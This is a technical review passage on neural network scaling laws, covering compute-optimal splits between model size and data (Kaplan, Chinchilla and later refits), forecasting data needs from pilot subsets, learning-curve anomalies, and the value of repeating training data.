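Bryant and Liu ran four experiments that trained networks on the same data many times over. Two used digits and stories. The other two trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and networks that predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (Darcy flow). They also refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs. Each time they held out about a tenth of the runs, either those that used the most compute or those with the most distinct data, and predicted them from the rest.

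They compared the law with five others, including the Chinchilla form, a 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated tokens, and the broken neural scaling law of Caballero and colleagues, which joins several power laws at smooth breaks. The table shows the typical error in the logarithm of the loss on the most expensive runs, where 0.10 means an error of roughly 10 per cent in the loss.

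| Runs | Chinchilla form | Muennighoff and colleagues | Broken law, two breaks | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.308 | 0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.138 | 0.083 |
| Darcy flow | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.411 | 0.169 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.336 | 0.183 |
| Chinchilla's own runs | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| Language models on repeated data | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.060 |

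The new law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by a median factor of 1.5 over the best rival. It did worse than a rival on the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, where even the Chinchilla form had lower error, and on the digit runs with the most data, where its error was 0.137 against the best rival's 0.124. One of the five published sets was so small that each test held out only four runs, and Bryant and Liu don't treat a narrow margin there as meaningful.

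The "overfitting" term often behaves like a plain data term. In the four experiments, γ was between 0 and 0.11, so doubling model size raised the term by at most 8 per cent. On single-pass language runs, where every token is new, U and D are equal, and the fit can't cleanly separate the effect of too little training from that of too little data. At the centre of Chinchilla's grid, the overfitting term supplies 64 per cent of h, which probably reflects this ambiguity more than real overfitting. Estimating the term properly requires runs on small datasets with several model sizes and many passes.

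### Equal epochs or equal steps?

A lab that compares subsets of different sizes must decide how long to train on each. Using the same number of epochs for every subset gives the smaller ones fewer parameter updates, while using the same number of steps means the model trains on each of their examples more times.

Suppose a lab has 100 million tokens of stories and wants to know how much worse a model would do if trained on a random 10 million of them. With the constants Bryant and Liu fitted to TinyStories, a 3.2-million-parameter transformer that makes five passes over the full set reaches a loss of 1.70 nats.

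| Training on the 10-million-token subset | Tokens processed | Loss | Apparent gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs: 5 passes | 50 million | 2.23 | 0.54 |
| Equal steps: 50 passes | 500 million | 1.88 | 0.18 |

The law predicts a gain of 0.19 if both runs train until they stop improving. The equal-epoch comparison makes the extra data look about three times as valuable because the run on the subset had a tenth of the training as well as a tenth of the data. Fitting a power law without a floor would give an exponent of 0.12 for the equal-epoch points and 0.04 for the equal-step points.

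Training for the same number of steps can also bias the result. The example assumes that the lab keeps the best checkpoint. If it scores the last one, a model trained on a small subset may have overfitted by then, and the extra data will again look more valuable than they are. The subset run also takes as much compute as the full run, so using it as a pilot saves nothing.

Few studies separate the effect of having less data from the effect of training for fewer steps. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), which studies how to discard the less useful examples in a dataset, trained its image classifiers for equal epochs and acknowledges that this puts the smaller dataset at a disadvantage in both examples and training steps. To separate the two effects, it defines a "matched iterations factor" that is 0 for equal epochs and 1 for equal steps. With half the data and a factor of 0.5, a run takes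 three quarters of the original steps. *Less is More* (2023) varied the number of epochs on subsets of CIFAR-10 while training networks to resist deliberately misleading images. Longer training raised accuracy on both ordinary and misleading images. Smaller subsets needed more epochs, although 100 seemed to be enough.

The cleanest solution is to measure several run lengths for each dataset size. Bryant and Liu trained one long run at a constant learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, then split off short branches in which the learning rate fell over the last 20 per cent of training. Each branch gives the final loss for a different run length, and the method takes much less compute than separate runs. A lab with only one run length per subset should at least report both epochs and steps, since Viering and Loog warn that the number of steps can depend on the dataset size and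 the batch size.

### When data cost money

A law with separate terms for distinct data and total training can also help us divide a budget between them. Bryant and Liu model the total cost as the price per distinct example times U, plus the price per operation times the compute, which is proportional to N · D. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when an extra dollar would reduce it by the same amount whether spent on parameters, distinct data or longer training.

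They solved this for a budget worth about 10^22 operations, using Chinchilla's exponents. The table's first column gives the price of a new token as the number of operations the same money would buy.

| Price of a new token, in operations | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Loss | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10^10 (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
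| 10^12 (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10^13 (expert labels or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

When data are free, the best training plan is the usual compute-optimal one. As data become more expensive, it becomes better to buy fewer tokens, train a smaller model and repeat the data more often. At web-text prices, the lab buys less than half as many tokens as it would if data were free, but the loss hardly changes.

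The predicted direction is more trustworthy than the numbers, because Bryant and Liu chose the constants of the overfitting term for illustration rather than measuring them. The law also assumes that a repeated example reduces undertraining as much as a new one, and it accounts for all the harm from repetition in a separate term for distinct data. A plan with 80 or 1,250 passes over the data relies heavily on that assumption.

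### Forecasting from a pilot

A lab with a small dataset and a performance target often wants to know how much more data it needs. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested how well subsets can predict this for image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each part of an image). They took a pilot of 10, 20 or 50 per cent of a full dataset, trained the same network on up to 17 subsets of the pilot, and fitted four formulas to the scores: a power law with a constant, a logarithm, an arctangent curve and an algebraic root. They then compared the forecasts with the scores the network reached when trained on larger subsets. The table gives the typical error for two of the formulas, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

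| Dataset | Formula | 10% pilot | 20% pilot | 50% pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classification | power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet, classification | arctangent | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, classification | power law | 39.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, classification | arctangent | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| nuScenes (driving scenes), 3-D detection | power law | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| nuScenes (driving scenes), 3-D detection | arctangent | 13.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

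A tenth of the data was too little for the power law to make good predictions on image classification, and even with half the data its predictions were off by 5 or 6 points. The network had a fixed size, so some of this error probably comes from it running out of capacity on the larger subsets, which could not be detected from the small ones.

A small mistake in predicting a model's score can lead to a large mistake in estimating how much data it needs. In one ImageNet example, the network needed 900,000 images to reach 67 per cent accuracy. With a pilot of 600,000 images, the four formulas were off by 1 to 6 per cent on the accuracy at 900,000 images, but by 120,000 to 310,000 images on the data needed. This happens because, if error is proportional to D^(−b), where D is the dataset size, the data needed to reach a given error is proportional to error^(−1/b). If the forecast of the error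 is 3 per cent too high, the estimate of the data needed is too high by about 10 per cent when b = 0.31, as in image classification, and by about 36 per cent when b = 0.095, as in language modelling.

The formula that forecast the score most accurately did not give the best estimate of how much data to collect. The arctangent curve gave the most accurate forecasts on ImageNet from a 10 per cent pilot, but it estimated that reaching the 67 per cent target would take about 4.5 million images, five times the number needed. The other three formulas usually underestimated how much data was needed.

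Lucas and colleagues recommend buying data in up to five rounds, refitting after each, and aiming slightly above the target by a margin tuned on an earlier task. On ImageNet, starting from a 10 per cent pilot, following the power law in its worst case meant collecting 43 per cent of the data needed with one round and 85 per cent with five. The margin raised the five-round figure to 107 per cent, but it is risky when there is only one round. For segmentation on nuScenes, it raised the amount collected from 58 per cent of the data needed to about 25 times too much. Lucas and colleagues simulated these purchases by reading the scores off a curve through existing runs.

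### How small subsets mislead a fit

Including points where the model is still guessing can distort a forecast even more than using too small a pilot. For example, suppose an image classifier with 1,000 classes has an error that stays at 99.9 per cent up to 25,000 images and then falls as D^(−0.31), close to what the Baidu group saw on ImageNet. A lab trains it on five subsets, each twice the size of the one before.

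| Images | Error |
|---|---|
| 6,250 | 99.9% |
| 12,500 | 99.9% |
| 25,000 | 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 80.6% |
| 100,000 | 65.0% |

A straight line fitted to all five points on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.155, half the true value. Extended to 800,000 images, it predicts an error of 51 per cent, but the true error is 34 per cent. It also predicts that reaching 34 per cent error takes about 11 million images, about 14 times the true number. A line fitted to only the last three points recovers the right exponent.

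This lab might conclude that more data is hardly worth buying, whereas the power-law fits of Lucas and colleagues mostly underestimated how much data to buy. The direction of the bias depends on which bend in the curve the pilot misses. Leaving out every run close to the guessing level prevents the lab's error. A law with a built-in ceiling, such as Bryant and Liu's, can use those runs without distorting the slope.

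Viering and Loog also advise retuning at each dataset size, because the best settings can depend strongly on size. They recommend allowing for a floor when fitting the learning curve, trying several formulas, and holding back some points to test the extrapolation, since a formula can overfit the curve just as a network can overfit its data. The largest subset is a natural choice to hold back.

### Curves that rise or cross

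All of these methods assume that more data never hurts. In 2022 Mohr and colleagues published LCDB 1.0, a database of learning curves, and concluded that the large majority were well-behaved. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) dispute this in *LCDB 1.1*. They trained 28 standard learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories, using four times as many training sizes as before and repeating each measurement 25 times. They counted a curve as well-behaved if error never rose with more data and the gains from extra data kept shrinking. On a carefully chosen group of 72 datasets, about 14 per cent of the curves failed significantly, compared with 8.1 per cent in the older database under the same tests.

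One form of failure is "peaking", where error rises to a hump and then falls again. In "dipping", error rises and doesn't recover within the measured range. In a "phase transition", error drops suddenly after a long flat stretch, much as it does for the classifier in the worked example. The test for peaking and dipping has a false-positive rate of up to 5 per cent, so the overall peaking rate of 4.4 per cent could be noise, while the dipping rate of 7.1 per cent probably isn't.

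The problem mostly affects a few methods. Decision trees failed on 1.5 per cent of curves and gradient boosting on 1.9 per cent, but small neural networks failed on 28 per cent and one type of support vector machine on 58 per cent. For linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method, the hump appears when the number of examples roughly equals the number of input features. Rescaling every input feature to the same average and spread largely fixed the problem in the neural networks, but rescaling to a common range did not always help. Some of the networks' humps were artefacts of how the batch size fitted into the training set size, which is another reason to report steps and epochs for every subset.

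In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, error sometimes rose as the training set grew. On curves where this happened, the typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger than on the others, even though it was measured on the same points used for fitting. They used default settings throughout, so tuning might remove some of the failures. Their datasets are also far smaller than those used for language models, so the results are most relevant to a lab that makes forecasts from a few thousand examples.

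A more flexible formula can follow such curves. The broken law of Caballero and colleagues can reproduce plateaus, bends and humps because it adds three parameters for each break: its position, the change in slope and how gradual that change is. But a fit can only place a break where the data already show one, so it misses any bend beyond the largest subset. This may be one reason the broken law did no better than the Chinchilla form in four of the six rows in the table of Bryant and Liu's tests.

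### Dividing a pilot budget among runs

A pilot for a language model usually consists of many runs of different sizes, and training them all to the end can take a lot of compute. The simplest approach is to give every model the same amount. Successive halving instead trains all the models briefly, drops the worse half, and gives the remaining compute to the rest, repeating this in each round. For example, with eight models and a budget of 24 units of compute, each model gets 1 unit in the first round, the best four get 2 more in the second, and the best two get another 4 in the third. The finalists have then trained for 7 units each, compared with 3 under an equal split.

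Halving works badly when learning curves cross, because a method that leads on a small subset may lose on a large one. Yan and colleagues tested halving with training set size as the budget. It nearly always found the best or second-best method in a group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in a group whose curves crossed frequently. The same problem occurs during language model training, where small models improve quickly and then level off, so plain halving tends to drop large models that would have overtaken them.

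In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by adding a statistical model that predicts how each loss curve will continue, and keeping the models with the lowest predicted future loss. They tested it on 90 training curves from language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the cases where plain halving missed the best model, adding the predictions lowered the best loss by up to 2.8 per cent on average. An equal split was 1 to 11 per cent worse than plain halving.

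The predictions mattered much less for estimating a scaling law, where plain halving did about as well without them. Schram and colleagues measured the area between the law from a low-compute pilot and the law from fully trained models (zero is a perfect match), and it ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. The largest compute saving was 98.7 per cent, which came from giving 20 models a total of 10^19 operations instead of the 7.7 × 10^20 needed to train them all fully. At that budget, the best loss was still about 0.6 nats above what full training would have reached. With ten times the budget, the saving was 93 per cent and the gap fell to just under 0.4 nats.

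## How should a fixed compute budget be split between model size and data?

A lab fits a scaling law mainly to decide how large a model to train with a fixed compute budget. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can process. If the model is too large, it trains on too few tokens to learn well. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to make full use of the tokens it processes. The compute-optimal size is between these extremes, where the loss is lowest for the budget.

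Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Both conclusions assume there is enough text that a run never has to repeat any.

### The 2020 answer

Kaplan and colleagues started from the formula for training on unlimited data that also gave their stopping rule, with the parameter law as its first term:

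L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

With α_N ≈ 0.077 and α_S ≈ 0.76, doubling the number of steps cuts the second term by 41 per cent, while doubling the model size cuts the first by only 5 per cent.

The compute needed for a training step depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a critical size the extra examples add little. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that this critical size depends on the loss L and not directly on the size of the network. It is about 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/α_B) tokens, with α_B ≈ 0.21. At a loss of 3 nats this is about a million tokens, and it doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent.

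A run with batch size B costs C = 6NBS, so S = C/(6NB). If C is fixed, a larger N lowers the first term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the second. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

(S_c/S)^α_S = (α_N/α_S) · (N_c/N)^α_N

The ratio α_N/α_S is about 0.1, so the best run stops when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level the network would eventually reach. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" assumes that researchers usually trained to within about 2 per cent of that level. Compared with that practice, stopping at 10 per cent reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less compute.

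At the optimum, each term is a fixed fraction of the loss L, so as the loss falls, model size N grows as L^(−13), batch size B as L^(−4.8) and the number of training steps S as L^(−1.3). Compute C is proportional to the product of the three, or about L^(−19). N therefore grows roughly as C^(13/19), or C^0.7, and the number of tokens D, which is B times S, grows roughly as C^0.3. The best sizes measured directly from the training runs gave similar exponents, N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. By these measured exponents, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens.

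They noticed that this rule couldn't hold forever. Under their joint law for data and model size, the dataset must grow as N^0.74, or C^0.54, to keep overfitting negligible, but the compute rule allows only half that exponent of C. They expected the two to conflict at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model 530 billion, but none was trained on more than about 300 billion tokens.

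### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways.

For the first, they trained each model size for four different run lengths spanning a factor of 16, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against model size formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. For the third, they fitted the sum of a floor, a model term and a data term to the final losses of all these runs:

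L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens for a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Best size at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 27 trillion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 94 trillion |

All three exponents for N are far below 0.73. The second method gave 0.50 when repeated on a different web dataset and 0.53 on code. The methods agree much less on the number of tokens, because the third method's slightly different exponent produces a large difference at a trillion parameters.

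### Deriving the best split

The formula gives the optimum directly. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The left side measures how much a 1 per cent increase in parameters would lower the loss, and the right side does the same for tokens. At the best split the two are equal. Solving for N and D gives

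N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing the second equation by the first gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = G^(−2) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, so D/N stays constant. The ratio rises with the budget if α is larger and falls if β is larger. The optimal split doesn't depend directly on the irreducible loss, so uncertainty about that loss affects the split only through the other fitted constants.

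Gopher used about 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the unrounded exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849, G is 1.30 and C/6 raised to its power is 3.1 × 10^10. Their product gives the size of the best model, 40 billion parameters, which trains on 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter. The first two methods gave an estimate of about 70 billion parameters.

### Testing the prediction

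Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of that range. They trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as was used for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher may have come from its better optimiser and slightly different tokeniser, and the two models were the only comparable runs at that scale. In a smaller, cleaner test using 10^21 operations, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size recommended in the Chinchilla paper, beat one of 4.7 billion, the size given by the 2020 rule.

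### A flaw in the published fit

The formula's preference for 40 billion parameters came from a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of points in a published figure, then refitted the formula:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refit gives N ∝ C^0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original constants imply a ratio estimated at about 70.

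They traced the problem to two causes. The procedure that searched for the best constants averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Early stopping also explains why the original study gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. In the refit, that exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, and B, the least certain constant, has a standard error of more than half its value.

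### Five ways to spend Gopher's budget

The table applies the refitted law to five plans. The first follows the 2020 rule, which sets N to 1.3 billion times C^0.73. Here C is half the training compute in petaflop-days, because a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute. Gopher's compute, calculated as 6ND, is slightly lower than that of the other plans.

| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
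|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.154 | 2.013 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Optimum, refitted constants | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| Optimum, original constants | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 0.099 | 0.062 | 1.978 |

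Gopher's data term is more than twice its model term, so more tokens would have helped it more than its extra parameters did. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.026 nats, but that is 14 per cent of the 0.18 nats by which Gopher's loss exceeds the irreducible loss. A model with Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about twice Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

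For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best split. Training a 40-billion-parameter model instead of a 72-billion one raises the loss by only 0.004 nats. Under the refitted law, reaching the same loss takes about 11 per cent more compute if the ratio of data to model size is off by a factor of three, and 58 per cent more if it is off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20 per cent more compute.

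### Why the two studies disagreed

The two rules nearly agree at small budgets. With two petaflop-days of compute, the 2020 rule gives 1.3 billion parameters and about 22 billion tokens, and the refitted Chinchilla law gives 1.1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. But the recommended model sizes grow at different rates as the budget increases, and by Gopher's budget they differ by almost a factor of seven.

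Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues set this reduction to last 131 billion tokens for every run, then used the loss partway through to represent shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25 per cent too long clearly raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. They also pointed out that most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million.

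Pearce and Song argued that leaving embeddings out of the parameter count makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really does, because the omission makes small models look much smaller but barely affects very large ones. To test this, they rewrote Chinchilla's law in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated 20 models over the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The exponent relating the best size to compute was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with refitted ones. They also trained five networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

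In the most thorough test, Porian and colleagues trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in a set-up close to the 2020 one, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent for N on two web datasets.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
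| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimates, which were therefore too low by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. With a small budget, a small model's best training length could be shorter than the warm-up. Small models therefore had to train on more tokens than they needed, so the best number of tokens barely grew with the budget and most of the extra compute went to model size. Batches of 524,000 tokens also left the small models with only a few hundred updates.

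Learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent, so it doesn't explain why the two studies disagreed. Matching the decay to the run length moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last row reaches Chinchilla's exponent with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that decay schedules had a smaller effect than the parameter count. Decay does lower the loss, so it is still useful for the final run.

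The starting exponent of about 0.85 in the table corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues got from their raw runs, before they adjusted for batch size and reached 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the optimiser but kept the other two errors, which suggests that the missing compute and the long warm-up together account for nearly all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song attribute almost all of the gap to the parameter count, but they did not test the warm-up. Both groups agree that the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute was the largest cause. The sizes of the steps in the table depend on the order in which Porian and colleagues made the corrections.

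All of these errors shrink as models grow. In a 100-billion-parameter model, the embeddings hold a negligible share of the parameters, and warm-up is a tiny part of the run. The mistake in 2020 was therefore to measure the slope at small budgets, where the errors were large, and extrapolate it to budgets where they would have been negligible.

### Does the best ratio stay near 20?

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those calculated from the architectures it describes. When they refitted the law with three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 in every case, falling by about 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase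 in compute.

They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made larger budgets seem to need more tokens per parameter. Including or leaving out embeddings produces this kind of error. The study gives good reason to think the rule holds despite small mistakes in the inputs, but because it reuses the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, it can't show whether a different dataset or training recipe would give a different ratio.

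Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, questioned the formula itself. They trained about 1,000 models on a mix of web text, mathematics and code, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. To let the benefit of extra data vary with model size, they proposed a law called Farseer:

L = U(N) + B(N) · D^(−A(N))

In Farseer, the loss floor, the scale of the data term and the data exponent all change with model size N. It has nine fitted constants, while the Chinchilla form has five. On six runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent and Chinchilla's was 2.68 per cent.

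They also concluded that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, and that 20 is right only for budgets of about 10^20 to 10^21 operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their own runs, where the best model size grew more slowly at higher budgets, so they warned that their rule might still make large models too big.

Videau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the runs that Li and colleagues had released. The outer exponent k in their interacting law, Skaling, doesn't change the formula derived above for the best split, because raising a positive sum to a positive power leaves its minimum in the same place. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β do change, and the recommended ratio changes with them.

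On the Farseer runs, α is smaller than β in the Skaling fit, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as C^(−0.11), or by about 22 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. In the additive Chinchilla form fitted to the same runs, the ratio rises slightly, as C^0.03. To check which was right, Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming any law. Two versions of this estimate gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, close to Skaling's. Extended to 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the direct estimates give 20 to 40.

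The direct estimates are the best evidence on these runs because they don't depend on the choice of formula. They cover only budgets up to about 4 × 10^21 operations, so the recommendation at 2 × 10^25 is an extrapolation. On Meta's runs, α is larger than β, so the best ratio rises by about 18 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture, and they note that learning rate and batch size can also affect this.

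Li and colleagues point out that a rising ratio of tokens to parameters matches the way developers trained recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. This is weak support, because developers have another reason to train on more tokens than the compute-optimal split requires. A lab planning a very large run should measure the trend with its own data and recipe, at several budgets, before relying on any single ratio. Loss changes little near the optimal split, so an error of a factor of two or three does little harm, but an error as large as the tenfold difference between the two extrapolations would matter.

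### Why developers train far past 20 tokens per parameter

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model in use performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a model half the size needs about half the compute to run. Porian and colleagues report that training medium-sized models beyond the compute-optimal point is increasingly common. They cite work by Sardana and Frankle showing that the best model is smaller when the developer includes the compute they expect to spend running it.

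Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the model with the lowest loss at Gopher's training budget has 72 billion parameters. A model with 36 billion can reach the same loss if it trains on 3.3 trillion tokens, about 93 per parameter, which takes 26 per cent more training compute. The smaller model uses about 72 billion fewer operations on every token it processes for users, so its total compute is lower after roughly 2 trillion of those tokens. A model with 18 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion training tokens, or 1,300 per parameter, and 4.5 times Gopher's training compute. How far below 72 billion parameters a developer should go therefore depends on how heavily people will use the model and whether there is enough text to train it.

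## How much is a second or tenth pass over the same data worth?

Training a small model to a low loss may take trillions of tokens, and many sources of text are much smaller. The simplest way to keep training is to repeat the text. By the best-known formula, a second pass over a corpus is worth about 97 per cent as much as the same number of fresh tokens, and a tenth pass about 58 per cent. Later work has found that these values depend on the model's size and the training recipe, and that a tenth pass can do harm. All of these results are for repeating a whole corpus equally, not a small part of a larger one.

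### Converting repeated tokens into fresh ones

The formula comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the journal version of a study first released in 2023. They trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the number of tokens processed, and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. For example, they trained models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each, using corpora that ranged from 178 billion distinct tokens seen once to 4 billion seen 44 times. They did not use early stopping, so that any overfitting would show in the final loss.

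Their law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces the number of tokens processed with the effective data:

D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes, and R* is a fitted constant. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction q of the pass before it, so the passes are worth 1, q, q² and so on. Their sum is very close to the formula when q is near 1, with R* = q/(1 − q). The fit gave R* ≈ 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The effective data can't exceed 1 + R*, or 16.4, times the size of the corpus, however often a lab repeats it.

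The table applies the formula. Its last column uses the data exponent of 0.353 that Muennighoff and colleagues used for C4.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the corpus | Value of the latest pass | Data term of the loss, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
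| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| unlimited | 16.4 | 0 | 0.37 |

The formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss across 182 runs, compared with 14 per cent for a law that treats repeated tokens as new.

### The four-pass rule

The 8.7-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. The full formula, which also discounts parameters beyond what the corpus can support, predicts a gap of about 0.7 per cent. The model's average score on 19 language tasks was essentially the same after four passes (26.8) as after one (26.2), but it was 18.3 after 44 passes.

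The rule that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh data comes from these results. The comparison is between runs that process the same number of tokens, so it does not mean that training should stop after four passes. A lab with no more text can usually lower the loss by continuing. On a corpus of 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss with roughly 20 to 60 times as many passes and parameters as in the compute-optimal single-pass run. A model with 146 million parameters did best with 59 passes, whether or not they removed duplicated text from the corpus. A few repeats were also only slightly worse than fresh data on OSCAR, a noisier web dataset.

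### When another pass does harm

Under this formula, extra passes can stop helping but can never raise the loss. In the runs with 44 passes, however, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula substantially underestimated the final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting. They argued that predicting the damage has little practical value because a developer can stop training or use a smaller model. Kim and colleagues, whose 300-million-parameter models also overfitted after too many passes, object that the formula rules out harm that regularly occurs.

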